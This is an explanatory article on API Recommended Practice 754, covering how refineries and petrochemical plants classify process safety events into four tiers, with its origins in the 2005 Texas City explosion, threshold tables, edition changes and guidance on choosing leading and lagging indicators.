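# API RP 754 and the four tiers of process safety indicators

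## Why the standard was written and what its four tiers are

API Recommended Practice 754, or RP 754, is a standard for measuring how well refineries and petrochemical plants prevent dangerous releases, fires and explosions. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the trade association of the US oil and gas industry, published the first edition in April 2010 and the fourth in August 2026. API wrote the standard after federal investigators looking into a refinery explosion in Texas found that the industry had no effective way to measure this kind of safety. RP 754 sorts performance indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 counts the most serious releases, and Tier 4 tracks the everyday management work that should prevent releases.

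### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations but cannot issue fines, published its report in 2007. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* describes how operators restarted a distillation tower after a maintenance outage. For more than three hours, they pumped flammable liquid into the 170-foot (52 m) tower without removing any. The level indicator showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound.

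Liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower and ran down it, and the rising pressure opened three relief valves. For six minutes they discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel for collecting such discharges. The drum was too small for the load, and its stack opened to the air with no flare to burn off flammable material, so liquid shot out of the top. It evaporated as it fell and formed a cloud that an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or around temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet (37 m) to the drum.

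The CSB's *Board Concludes American Petroleum Institute Has Made "Acceptable" Progress on Recommendation* (2012) reports that Texas City had a very low personal injury rate, and that the explosion came on the day of a luncheon to celebrate low injury rates. Yet 23 people had died at the refinery in the previous 30 years, and BP's rate gave a death the same weight as any other recordable injury. In earlier years, eight serious releases had come from the blowdown stack involved in the explosion, and liquid had risen too high in the tower during most startups. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated these events, and an injury rate would not count them unless someone was hurt.

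An independent panel led by James Baker, the former US secretary of state, had already reached the same view of BP's five US refineries in January 2007. The panel said BP had "mistakenly interpreted" improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety, Uchenna Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. The CSB extended the finding to refining and chemicals generally and criticized the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

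### Process safety, containment and barriers

Process safety means preventing releases of hazardous material or energy, while personal safety covers everyday injuries such as falls. *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), illustrates the difference with a worker who falls from a ladder in a process unit. The fall is a personal safety accident, even if the injury is serious, unless a chemical release caused it, in which case it is a process safety matter.

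Primary containment is the tank, vessel, pipe or other equipment designed to hold a material. A loss of primary containment is any unplanned or uncontrolled release from it, including releases of non-toxic and non-flammable materials such as steam and nitrogen. If someone leaves a drain valve open and a storage tank empties into the dike around it, the tank has lost primary containment even if the dike, which is secondary containment, catches all the material.

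A protection layer, also called a barrier, is any equipment, control or procedure that stops a hazard from causing harm. API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2010), the first edition of RP 754, describes these barriers in its introduction using a model from the British psychologist James Reason. Each barrier is a slice of Swiss cheese, its weaknesses are the holes, and harm follows when the holes line up. At Texas City, for example, the startup procedure, the level indicator, the alarm and the blowdown drum all failed on the same day. The introduction also includes a later version by Christopher Hart, in which the slices are spinning disks whose holes keep changing size, because the state of a real barrier changes from week to week.

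Lagging indicators measure harm or failure that has already happened, such as the number of fires in a year. Leading indicators are meant to warn beforehand, such as the share of inspections on critical equipment that a site completed on time. In practice the two overlap. Gomez (2012), in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754*, described a sequence of maintenance failures: a company designs its audits badly, carries them out badly, delays the repairs they call for, and lets corrosion become visible before something leaks. Each step is a lagging indicator of the one before it and a leading indicator of the next. API (2012), testifying at a CSB hearing, quoted the sociologist Andrew Hopkins as saying that whether an indicator is called leading or lagging is "ultimately of little consequence" so long as it measures whether the controls work.

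### The four tiers

A Tier 1 event is a loss of primary containment with the greatest consequences, and a Tier 2 event is one with lesser consequences that still meets a set threshold. Under the third edition (2021), a release that kills a worker is Tier 1, while one that causes a recordable injury without time off work is Tier 2, unless another consequence makes it Tier 1. Tier 3 indicators count challenges to safety systems that did not lead to a Tier 1 or Tier 2 event, such as a vessel exceeding its safe operating limit, a demand on a relief device, a pipe inspection with results outside the acceptable range, or a small leak. If BP had set a proper limit for the liquid level at Texas City, each overfull startup would have counted under Tier 3. Tier 4 indicators, such as overdue safety actions, training completed on schedule and emergency drills held, measure operating discipline and how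 well the management system works.

API draws the tiers as a pyramid because a plant should have very few events at the top and many more small failures and observations lower down. The shape also reflects a hypothesis, set out in AIChE's *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, that a major event may be close if minor ones become more frequent. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, cites the safety researcher Andrew Hale on an older accident triangle, which many readers wrongly took to mean that minor accidents of any kind are precursors of major ones. That misreading helps explain how an operator could be reassured by a low number of sprains and falls. RP 754 avoids this mistake by leaving out personal accidents that have no direct link to the site's response to a release. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022)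 acknowledges that no defined line separates Tier 3 from Tier 4, and that much depends on what a company calls a near miss.

API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for nationwide public reporting and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use, because RP 754 sets standard definitions only for Tier 1 and Tier 2 events. Companies can therefore compare their Tier 1 and Tier 2 totals, but each company defines its own Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators to suit its equipment and operating history. API (2024) called these lower tiers too specific to each facility for benchmarking across the industry.

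### The documents behind the standard, and its editions

Britain's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published HSG254, a step-by-step guide to developing process safety indicators, in 2006. That year, CCPS set up a committee to find measures that companies across the chemical and petroleum industries could share. On March 20, 2007, the CSB recommended that API and the United Steelworkers (USW), the major union in the industry, jointly develop two consensus standards, one on worker fatigue and one on process safety indicators. The second was to cover leading and lagging indicators for national public reporting, along with indicators for individual sites.

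CCPS published its guidance first, in December 2007, and API built on its definitions. The original CCPS "process safety incident", a potentially catastrophic release, became the basis for the Tier 1 event. CCPS sorts its metrics into three classes. Lagging metrics cover incidents above a severity threshold, near-miss metrics cover incidents with little or no consequence, and leading metrics track the work processes and protection layers that prevent incidents. Near-miss metrics can also include weaknesses that a company finds by checking its systems, which is one reason the boundaries between the lower tiers of the pyramid are unclear. API began work in May 2008 and published RP 754 on April 22, 2010. CCPS revised its guide in 2011 so that a company could classify a serious event the same way using either document.

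Because wells differ from refineries, the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) publishes Report 456, which adapts the RP 754 framework to "upstream" work, meaning drilling for oil and gas and producing them. *The new IOGP 456 3rd Ed* (Malaspina, 2024) describes the adaptations. Primary containment includes the well's casing and the valves at the wellhead. Rigs and well equipment count as part of the process only while they are connected to the well. A loss of drilling mud or an underground blowout falls outside Tiers 1 and 2 if nothing escapes above ground, above the seabed or onto the rig floor. The third edition of Report 456 contains 112 worked examples, up from 74, and adds a classification for incidents in which a crew has trouble controlling a well. Severity weighting of Tier 1 events, which API made mandatory in 2021, is optional in this edition.

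Each new edition of Report 456 has followed a revision of RP 754 by about two years:

| RP 754 | Published | IOGP Report 456 |
|---|---|---|
| First edition | April 2010 | First edition, 2011 |
| Second edition | April 2016 | Second edition, November 2018 |
| Third edition | 2021 | Third edition, May 2023 |
| Fourth edition | August 2026 | No matching edition yet |

API's *Recommended Practice 754* dates the third edition to August 2021, but the CSB dates it to April 2021. API's announcement of the fourth edition (2026) lists inflation-adjusted cost thresholds among the changes. The new edition keeps the division between public and internal tiers.

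### What a "recommended practice" obliges a company to do

RP 754 is voluntary. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body, approved it, but ANSI checks only that the drafting committee followed certain procedures and does not judge the technical content. Gomez, then the CSB's director of recommendations, explained in 2012 that such standards have no force of law unless a government adopts them or refers to them in a regulation.

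In RP 754, API defines "shall" as a minimum requirement for conformance and "should" as advice that a company may decline. Conformance requires indicators at all four tiers, so a company that tracks only Tiers 1 and 2 cannot claim to conform, although this alone does not break the law. Conformance does not excuse a company from any legal duty, and OSHA's rules prevail where RP 754 conflicts with them. The practice also applies to plants outside OSHA's process safety regulation. Its exclusions include pipelines outside the site boundary, office fires and routine emissions allowed by a permit.

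In its 2012 evaluation, *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the CSB warned that because the document was called a recommended practice, users might not know whether it counted as accepted good engineering practice, which OSHA's process safety regulation requires companies to follow for their equipment. Companies still adopted it quickly. By API's count, the companies that reported their 2011 figures to API held 91% of US refining capacity.

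### The dispute over who wrote it

On August 4, 2009, the USW withdrew from the talks on both standards. *Steelworkers, API Part Ways on Refinery Fatigue Standard* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2009) reports the union's complaints that 22 oil companies had one vote each while the unions had three in total, and that API had shut out environmental and public interest groups. API replied that the union was pursuing its position in national wage bargaining, that API had repeatedly asked the USW to send more representatives, and that ANSI had found no fault with the process.

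API's own list of the indicators committee's members, which Keim (2012) showed to the CSB in *ANSI/API RP-754*, is only slightly less lopsided than the union's figure. It has eleven refiners, two chemical companies, five associations, three unions, one engineering firm, one academic center and one government body, the CSB. The USW later told the US Senate that "a dozen or more" companies outvoted it on almost every issue, which fits the list better than 22 does.

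Both sides gave their accounts at the CSB's hearing in Houston on July 23, 2012. USW's *Leading and Lagging Indicator Metrics* (2012) argued that giving every attendee a vote had favored whoever could afford to send the most people. As a result, it said, the majority had defined releases routed to a flare as non-events because the equipment worked as designed, while the union wanted them in a publicly reported tier. Its example again came from Texas City, where BP had flared 513,793 pounds (about 233 tonnes) of hydrocarbons over 40 days in April and May 2010 without a reportable Tier 1 or Tier 2 event. The union wanted OSHA to lead a new group and, eventually, a separate regulator with enforceable rules. It also complained that there would be no site-specific reporting. If API's description of the first edition is accurate, that complaint goes too far, because each site had to give its employees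 its figures for all four tiers every year and offer the local community a summary of the first two.

API testified that it had made "extensive efforts" to recruit a broad range of stakeholders and had formed a consensus committee with members from academia, industry, government and labor. It was seeking a more diverse group for the second edition, with more members from abroad.

The CSB largely agreed with the union about the committee's membership. It found that even before the USW left, the committee was "far too heavily weighted towards industry representatives". The committee had no community leaders, regulators, environmental groups or statisticians. The lack of statisticians mattered because the board also doubted that most sites would have enough Tier 1 and Tier 2 events to measure. Still, the board voted two to one to rate API's response acceptable and leave the recommendation open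 pending a revision.

API's half of the recommendation took ten more years to close. On October 25, 2022, after reviewing the third edition, the board voted for "acceptable alternative action". The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) explains that API had produced an approved standard with the indicators and methods the board had asked for. API had also invited wide participation, but membership was voluntary, and the civic, regulatory, environmental and scientific members the board had wanted never joined. The board closed the union's half on March 30, 2023. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) credits the USW with taking part in 10 of the committee's 11 meetings and calls in 2008 and 2009.

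## Deciding whether a release is a Tier 1 or Tier 2 event

A company classifies an event by asking five questions in order. Is the activity within the scope of RP 754? Did the event involve a process? Did material escape from primary containment? Did any Tier 1 consequence follow? If not, did any Tier 2 consequence follow? If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the event is neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2, even if someone died. A single Tier 1 consequence makes the event Tier 1, and a company never counts the same event in both tiers. API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) gives the criteria from RP 754's third edition for each question.

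### Scope, process and containment

The third edition covers a ship, truck or rail car from the first step of connecting it to the process to the last step of disconnecting it. For a ship, that can mean from the first line ashore to the last line removed. A parked rail car waiting for a free unloading station or for daylight is still in transport and out of scope. If it is waiting because the plant's tanks have no room, it is serving as on-site storage, and a leak from it counts. The edition also excludes laboratories (but not pilot plants), vehicle fueling, and new construction that has never been part of a process and is physically isolated from one. On a shared site, the company responsible for operating the unit counts the event.

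"Process" includes storage tanks, boiler houses, wastewater treatment and warehouses for raw materials or products, as well as production units. It does not include new equipment under test. In a CCPS example, a crew is pressure-testing new equipment with drinking water when a valve comes loose and the whipping hose kills a worker. The death counts as an occupational fatality but not as a process safety event.

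A release counts as a loss of primary containment if it is either unplanned or uncontrolled. CCPS gives the example of a steam trap, a device that periodically discharges condensed water from a steam line. The trap discharges beside a walkway and burns a passing operator's ankle, and the operator misses work. The trap worked as designed, but nobody planned when it would discharge or controlled where the discharge went, so the event is Tier 1. If an explosion inside a vessel causes $100,000 of damage but nothing escapes, the event is not Tier 1. If the explosion breaks the vessel open, the company must check the list of consequences, because the release does not have to come before the explosion.

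### The two lists of consequences

| Consequence (third edition, 2021) | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to an employee or contractor | Death, or an injury with days away from work | Any other recordable injury |
| Harm to a third party, such as a visitor or resident | Death or hospital admission | No criterion |
| Official community evacuation or shelter order | Any, even as a precaution | No criterion |
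| Fire or explosion | Direct cost of $100,000 or more | Direct cost of $2,500 or more, but under $100,000 |
| Relief discharge or upset emission | Tier 1 threshold quantity and one of four further consequences | Tier 2 threshold quantity and one of the same four |
| Unignited release of any other kind | Tier 1 threshold quantity | Tier 2 threshold quantity |

An injury is recordable if it needs more than first aid, restricts work or causes loss of consciousness, among other criteria. The Tier 2 injury criterion covers only employees and contractors. If a release burns a visitor who is treated in an emergency room and sent home, the injury alone does not make the event Tier 1 or Tier 2.

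Direct cost covers repairs, replacement of damaged property, cleanup and disposal. It excludes lost production, fines, emergency crews and purely cosmetic damage. It also excludes the part whose failure caused the leak, unless the resulting fire damaged that part further. For Tier 2, some companies use the rule of thumb that damage needing repair probably cost at least $2,500.

### Threshold quantities and the one-hour rule

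The third edition sorts hazardous materials into eight threshold release categories. The most toxic have the lowest thresholds. Steam, hot water and compressed air have no threshold, so a release of them counts only if it causes another listed consequence, such as an injury.

| Category (third edition) | Example | Tier 1 outdoors | Tier 1 indoors | Tier 2 outdoors | Tier 2 indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
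| 1 | Materials in the most toxic inhalation class | 5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.25 kg |
| 5 | Flammable gases | 500 kg | 50 kg | 50 kg | 25 kg |
| 6 | Lighter crude oils | 1,000 kg | 100 kg | 100 kg | 50 kg |
| 7 | Heavy crude oils; nitrogen | 2,000 kg | 200 kg | 200 kg | 100 kg |
| 8 | Strong acids and bases | None | None | 1,000 kg | 500 kg |

The indoor Tier 1 threshold for categories 1 to 7 is a tenth of the outdoor one, because walls confine the material, people are closer to it and they have fewer ways out. A structure with four walls, a floor and a roof counts as indoors even if its doors are open or fans are running. The first edition (2010) set the indoor threshold at half the outdoor one. In Chemical Processing's *Process Safety* (2017), Kelly Keim, vice-chair of the drafting committee, explained that the committee lowered it after modeling how gas spreads. Even in a well-ventilated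 enclosure, a tenth of the outdoor quantity could have similar consequences.

A company can categorize a material by its transport hazard class or by the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), the United Nations scheme for labeling chemical hazards. The two do not always agree, so the company must choose one and keep to it. If a substance has several hazards, such as toxicity and flammability, the company uses the category that gives the more severe tier. The standard's table also gives some thresholds in barrels. These do not exactly match the weight thresholds, so a company should not switch between the two from one event to the next.

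What counts is the largest amount that escaped in any one-hour period. The following cases apply the third edition's thresholds to a flammable gas that does not ignite, does not come from a relief device or permitted source, and has no other listed consequence:

| Release | Most in any one hour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 600 kg outdoors in 40 minutes | 600 kg | Tier 1 |
| 1,000 kg outdoors, evenly over four hours | 250 kg | Tier 2 |
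| 1,000 kg outdoors over four hours, with 600 kg in the first | 600 kg | Tier 1 |
| 30 kg outdoors within an hour | 30 kg | Neither |
| 30 kg indoors within an hour | 30 kg | Tier 2 |
| 40 kg an hour outdoors for a week (6,720 kg) | 40 kg | Neither |

Often nobody knows how long a leak lasted. If someone leaves a drain valve open overnight, the crew may find only the spill. CCPS advises companies to assume one hour in such cases. A company that finds it has lost 1,000 kg of flammable gas outdoors must therefore classify the event as Tier 1 unless it can show that the gas escaped slowly. When the duration is known, the company counts the time until the release ends, even if the crew contained the material earlier.

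### Relief discharges and upset emissions

When a pressure relief device opens, it may have prevented a vessel from bursting. API still treats every such discharge as a loss of primary containment, because nobody planned it. However, the quantity alone does not make the discharge Tier 1 or Tier 2. It must reach the threshold quantity within an hour and also have at least one of four consequences:

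- liquid falls to the ground from the discharge, which API calls rainout;
- material reaches a potentially unsafe location;
- people on the site have to shelter or evacuate, other than as a precaution;
- officials protect the public in some way, such as by closing a road, even as a precaution.

The same test applies when an automatic safety system or an operator releases pressure in an emergency. It also applies to upset emissions, which are emissions that exceed the permit conditions for a source such as a furnace stack. Any of these releases can still be Tier 1 or Tier 2 for another reason, such as an injury.

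A location is unsafe if the discharge could expose people at ground level or on a raised platform to a flammable mixture, a toxic or corrosive material, or dangerous heat. It does not matter whether anyone is there. The blowdown stack at Texas City would have met this description, because its discharge formed a flammable cloud near the ground. Places with a known hazard are exempt if the site controls access to them.

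If a relief device discharges to a flare, the company measures the quantity where it leaves the device but judges the consequences where the discharge reaches the air. Suppose 800 kg of flammable gas passes through a relief valve in half an hour and a flare burns it safely. The quantity is above the Tier 1 threshold, but none of the four consequences follows, so the event is neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2. If the same 800 kg leaks outdoors from a pipe joint without igniting, the event is Tier 1.

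### Disputed calls and common errors

CCPS publishes worked examples consistent with API's own answers in the third edition. In many of them, the classification depends on whether an injury is connected to a release. An operator who slips on a chronically oily floor and misses work has had a personal accident. If the same injury happens while the operator is responding to a small spill, the event is Tier 1, even though the spill is below the threshold. If it happens hours later, during cleanup, it is a personal accident. If a worker runs from a minor fire, falls down stairs and misses eight days of work, the fire is a Tier 1 event, provided there is reason to think the worker ran out of fear of the fire.

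Planned releases are harder to classify, because the company has to decide whether the release remained under control. In one example, a crew fills a reactor with nitrogen, puts up barriers and warning signs, and limits entry. A contractor bypasses these controls, enters and dies. CCPS does not count this as a process safety event, because the nitrogen release was planned and controlled. In a second example, which is a Tier 1 event, someone mistakenly connects a nitrogen hose to air-powered tools inside a vessel, and a worker collapses and dies.

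A third example is harder to reconcile with the first. During a planned removal of hot catalyst, a worker who was not assigned to the task and lacked some of the protective equipment approaches the reactor and is burned. CCPS rates the event Tier 2 because the catalyst reached a worker and was therefore not under control. In both examples, a worker went somewhere they were not supposed to be under the plan. The difference seems to be that the contractor in the first example deliberately defeated physical barriers.

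Companies can also confuse a recordable injury with one that causes days away from work, which is the distinction between Tier 2 and Tier 1 injuries. One of CCPS's own examples has this problem. Residual chemical splashes three contractors, and one suffers "a recordable injury". CCPS classifies the event as Tier 1 because the injury led to a day away from work, but the case description mentions no lost day. Without a lost day or any other Tier 1 consequence, the event would be Tier 2.

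### Severity weights

Tier 1 has no upper limit, so it includes both a sprained ankle during an evacuation and a disaster like Texas City. The severity weight separates such events. Under the third edition, a company scores each Tier 1 event in five categories and adds up the points:

| Points | People | Fire or explosion cost | Release, in multiples of the Tier 1 threshold | Community | Off-site cleanup cost |
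|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker's recordable injury | $100,000 to $1 million | 1 to 3 | Shelter or evacuation under 3 hours | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | Worker's injury with days away | $1 million to $10 million | 3 to 9 | Shelter over 3 hours, or evacuation of 3 to 24 hours | $1 million to $10 million |
| 9 | One worker's death, or one third party in hospital | $10 million to $100 million | 9 to 27 | Evacuation of 24 to 48 hours | $10 million to $100 million |
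| 27 | Several workers' deaths, or one third party's death | $100 million or more | 27 or more | Evacuation over 48 hours | $100 million or more |

An event can score up to 27 points in each of the five categories, for a maximum total of 135. Harm to wildlife can also add points in the last column. Only material that escapes secondary containment counts toward the release score, but a company must include any vapor that rises from a spill inside a dike.

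Suppose 2,000 kg of flammable gas escapes outdoors within an hour and does not ignite. One worker is injured and misses work, and officials order the community to shelter for two hours. The release is four times the 500 kg threshold, which adds 3 points. The injury adds another 3 and the shelter order adds 1, for a total of 7 points.

API cautions that a higher score does not mean a "worse" event, and that points in one category are not equivalent to points in another. For example, the release column does not apply to fires and explosions, so if the same gas had ignited and caused $500,000 of damage, the event would have lost 3 points and gained 1, for a total of 5. Points are also capped, so the 15 deaths at Texas City would score 27 points for harm to people, the same as two deaths.

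The committee for the second edition considered making severity weights mandatory, as they have been since 2021, but voted against it.

### How the editions moved the line

The same event can fall into different tiers under different editions of RP 754. A fire that caused $60,000 of damage and had no other listed consequence is Tier 1 under the first edition and Tier 2 under the second and third.

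| Criterion | First edition (2010) | Second edition (2016) | Third edition (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire or explosion cost for Tier 1 | $25,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Tier 1 indoor threshold, as a share of the outdoor one | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Nitrogen and similar gases | No threshold quantity | Category 7 | Category 7 |
| Outdoor releases of strong acids and bases | Tier 1 or Tier 2 | Tier 1 or Tier 2 | Tier 2 only |
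| Releases of moderate acids and bases | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | No threshold quantity |

Chemical Processing reported that the committee raised the fire threshold in 2016 because it thought $25,000 was too low compared with the other Tier 1 criteria. The Tier 2 minimum stayed at $2,500, so the change moved some fires from Tier 1 to Tier 2 without reducing the combined total. The second edition made other criteria stricter. It added nitrogen and similar gases because a large release can displace oxygen in the air, and it specified that precautionary evacuations of the public count.

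In 2021, API and CCPS lowered releases of corrosive acids and bases by one tier because, according to CCPS, they had tended to do less harm than releases of toxic or flammable materials. CCPS acknowledged that the number of reported events might fall even if companies spilled as much as before. Event counts from before and after the change may therefore not be comparable.

The GHS option was also new in 2021. API had chosen transport classes in 2010 because they account for how readily a toxic chemical evaporates as well as how poisonous it is. The committee for the second edition later studied GHS at length but rejected proposals to use all its classes, because some do not distinguish between strong and weak hazards. For example, GHS would have treated ethanol as the same cancer hazard as a chemical that some studies found to be 100 million times as potent. The committee also wanted to keep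 the focus on immediate dangers such as fire. The third edition offers GHS as an alternative to transport classes and relies mainly on the GHS categories for immediate hazards, including flammability and toxicity by inhalation.

API's announcement of the fourth edition (August 2026) lists an inflation adjustment to both tiers' cost thresholds, refined guidance on fires, explosions and unignited releases, and a better assessment of how hazardous different unignited releases are. It gives no new dollar amounts or quantities. If the Tier 2 minimum has risen along with the Tier 1 figure, the least costly fires will drop out of the combined total, which did not happen in 2016.

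### Releases that go uncounted

In July 2012, Gomez told the CSB's hearing that Tiers 1 and 2 omitted events that revealed failures in the process. Gomez's examples included releases in which the controls "functioned as designed", emissions allowed by law, slow leaks, and leak fires that crews kept under control with steam lances (pipes that direct steam at a leak). The union made a similar complaint about the 2010 flaring at Texas City.

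API judges relief discharges by their consequences, reasoning that engineers design relief systems to disperse or destroy the material safely, so a discharge becomes serious when that fails. Discharges without such a consequence, and releases too small for Tier 2, belong in Tier 3. A site can record them there, but they don't appear in the public figures. The CSB's point applies to this omission, because a relief valve opens when pressure has risen too far, which is worth knowing even if the flare then burns everything.

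Later editions dealt with part of the objection. Like the first edition, the third excludes routine emissions, but it requires companies to assess any that exceed permit conditions. It also counts a leak of any length if the amount released in one hour reaches the threshold, so Gomez's statement that the thresholds covered only releases of an hour or less does not apply to it. But a leak of 40 kg of flammable gas an hour can still continue outdoors for a week without reaching Tier 2.

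The objection about leak fires still applies to the third edition. The threshold quantities cover only unignited releases, so a burning leak counts as a Tier 1 or Tier 2 event only if it causes a listed consequence, such as an injury, a community evacuation or at least $2,500 of damage. If a crew keeps the flames away from equipment until the fuel runs out, the fire can fall outside both tiers no matter how much material burns.

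## Choosing indicators for Tiers 3 and 4

Under RP 754, companies choose their own indicators for Tiers 3 and 4. API suggests indicators for these tiers but does not prescribe any, as it explained in its 2012 testimony to the CSB, *Process Safety Indicators for Major Accident Prevention*.

### What Tier 3 counts

The first edition of RP 754 (2010) and CCPS's 2022 guide, which follows the third edition (2021), give the same four main examples of Tier 3 indicators. A company can use some or all of them and add its own.

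One type of near miss is an excursion beyond a safe operating limit, the boundary the site has set for pressure, temperature, level or another condition. Plants usually also have a narrower operating range that keeps the product within specification. CCPS lists departures from this range as near misses too, even if the process stays within its safety limits. A site that counts them will record far more excursions than one that counts only breaches of the safety limits.

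Another example is an inspection that finds primary containment outside acceptable limits, such as a pipe wall that has become too thin. CCPS records one event for each vessel or tank, regardless of how many measurements fall short. CCPS also treats failed safety devices as near misses. Its examples include an emergency vent line completely blocked by iron scale and a rupture disk with its shipping cover still on.

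A demand on a safety system occurs when conditions require the system to act, for example when pressure opens a relief valve or a high level shuts down a compressor. The demand counts whether or not the system works. CCPS excludes mechanical shutdowns that protect the machine but do not help prevent a release.

The last of the four is a release of a hazardous substance below the Tier 2 threshold. CCPS's definition of a near miss includes such releases if they are "significant" but sets no minimum quantity, so each company has to decide how small a leak to record.

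### What Tier 4 measures

Most of the Tier 4 measures below come from CCPS, and the one for drills comes from API's 2012 testimony.

| Area | Typical measure |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical equipment | Inspections completed on time, as a share of those due |
| Repairs | Production time with a safety-critical item in a failed state, as a share of all production time |
| Action items | Overdue items, as a share of items due |
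| Training | Planned sessions completed on time; people who pass the assessment at the first attempt |
| Management of change | Changes that went through the site's review, as a share of all changes that required it |
| Emergency response | Drills completed by operators and emergency crews |
| Fatigue | Overtime as a share of standard hours; extended shifts per person |

The choice of denominator can change the result considerably. If 40 actions from a site's hazard studies have reached their due date and 10 are still open, the overdue rate is 25%. CCPS also offers a version that divides by all open actions, including those not yet due. If the site has 200 open actions, the same 10 overdue actions give a rate of 5%.

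Management of change is the procedure for reviewing the risks of a change to equipment, chemicals, controls or staffing before anyone makes it. Changes that bypass the procedure leave no review record, so CCPS has auditors search maintenance work orders and control-system programming, and interview staff. If they find 45 reviewed changes and 5 that bypassed the review, the review rate is 90%. A separate audit checks whether the completed reviews followed every step.

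To monitor fatigue, CCPS suggests tracking the median, the mean and the top 10% of overtime. The top 10% matters because average overtime can look moderate while a few operators work most of their days off. CCPS counts time spent staying late for training or a safety meeting as part of an extended shift, but not normal handover time.

### From an accident scenario to an indicator

The British guide *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, HSE 2006) sets out a method for choosing among these measures. A site first lists its major accident scenarios and their immediate causes, such as corrosion, overfilling or a valve left open. It then identifies the controls that prevent each cause or limit the harm, and defines success for each control. For inspection and maintenance, success might mean that no safety-critical equipment breaks down because of wear.

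For each important control, the site sets a lagging indicator that shows whether the control achieved its intended result. It then identifies the most important parts of the control by asking which tasks people must do correctly every time, which parts tend to deteriorate and which activities are most frequent. Each of these parts gets a leading indicator. HSE calls this pairing "dual assurance". The lagging indicator can count failures that don't involve a release, such as alarms that fail during a test, so both indicators can fall within Tiers 3 and 4.

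HSE applies the method to a chemical storage site with 160 tanks. The site identifies ten controls and allows at most one lagging and two leading indicators for each. For inspection and maintenance, it considers a common measure, the share of inspections completed on schedule, but prefers the share of equipment that works to specification when tested, because that is closer to the result it wants. It rejects a count of fires caused by static electricity because such fires should be rare and their cause is hard to establish.

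Paired leading and lagging indicators can give conflicting results. If the leading indicators are poor but the lagging one is satisfactory, HSE suggests that the site is probably measuring something too remote from the critical control. If the leading indicators are good but the lagging one is poor, the control is probably ineffective. A site with poor maintenance and few failures may instead have been lucky so far, since HSE also points out that chance often determines whether a failure has minor or catastrophic results.

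For each leading indicator, the management team sets a tolerance, the point at which senior managers must be told. HSE does not want the person responsible for the activity to set it. The team reviews the indicators every few years, because new processes, changes in design or the loss of experienced staff can alter the main risks.

IOGP gives similar advice for oil and gas production in Report 456, which asks companies to monitor barriers at several levels, including those that prevent an incident and those that stop it from escalating. Leading indicators help maintain the strength of barriers, while lagging indicators measure defects, events and consequences. IOGP's *Standardization of barrier definitions* divides barriers into hardware and human categories, so that a company can match its Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators to each. For a tank, the indicators would cover the operator who stops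 the pump as well as the instruments.

### A worked example: overfilling a tank

Suppose a terminal pumps gasoline from ships into ten outdoor tanks and completes 100 fills every three months. An operator watches the level gauge and stops each fill. If the level rises too far, an alarm alerts the operator. If it keeps rising, a separate sensor triggers a trip, which closes the inlet valve automatically.

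Under the third edition, the outdoor Tier 1 threshold for gasoline is 1,000 kg. At a pumping rate of 500 tonnes an hour, an overflowing tank would spill that much in about seven seconds. The terminal therefore needs indicators that respond well before a tank overflows. HSE's guide gives no numerical limits for such a site, so the limits here are illustrative.

| Indicator | Limit | Action when the site crosses it |
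|---|---|---|
| Tier 3: high-level alarms during filling | 2 per 100 fills | The operations manager reviews the planned volume, the pumping rate and the communication between ship and shore for each fill |
| Tier 3: automatic trips | Zero | The site stops filling that tank until it knows why neither the operator nor the alarm stopped the fill |
| Tier 4: level-instrument tests done on time and passed | At least 95% of tests due | Technicians complete overdue tests within a week, repair failed instruments and check others of the same model; a tank with a failed trip stays out of use |

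The terminal sets its safe operating limit at the alarm level, so each alarm also indicates an excursion. It counts trips separately because a trip means two earlier layers have failed to stop the fill.

Suppose that 40 instrument tests fall due in one quarter. Technicians complete 38 on time, and 36 of those instruments pass. The indicator counts only tests that were both on time and successful, so the result is 90% and the site has to act. If the terminal measured only punctuality, the result would be 95%, which would meet the limit. Technicians must record each instrument's condition before they adjust it. If they adjust a faulty sensor first and then record a pass, the indicator misses the fault.

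The terminal should read the two tiers together. If the instruments pass their tests but alarms become more frequent, operators may be relying on the alarm to know when to stop. The manager should then look at procedures, workload and communication. If there are no alarms but many instruments fail their tests, the low count is not reassuring, because a broken alarm cannot add to it. This is why a count of high-level alarms would have missed the overfilling at Texas City.

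### How the figures can mislead

A rise in near-miss reports can mean that a plant is becoming more dangerous or that its staff are reporting more of what they see. CCPS treats a growing number of near misses as a warning of a more serious event, but considers an increase soon after a reporting program begins a good sign. A site can look for clues in records that do not depend on people choosing to report, such as automatic logs of trips. If reports rise while logged trips stay level, better reporting is the more likely explanation.

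Automatic records also make figures harder to manipulate. In testimony to the CSB (2012), agency attorney Kara Kane described companies whose computers enter alarms directly into a database. Computers can also log trips, but some indicators depend on people reporting events, such as a truck backing into a pipe.

Completion rates do not show how well people did a task. In its storage-site example, HSE rejected the share of emergency exercises completed on schedule because it did not show whether the emergency system worked. HSE instead chose the share of shutdown systems that worked when tested and the share of people who took the correct action in an emergency. CCPS's measure of first-time passes in training gives some indication of whether the training worked, but its usefulness depends on how demanding the test is.

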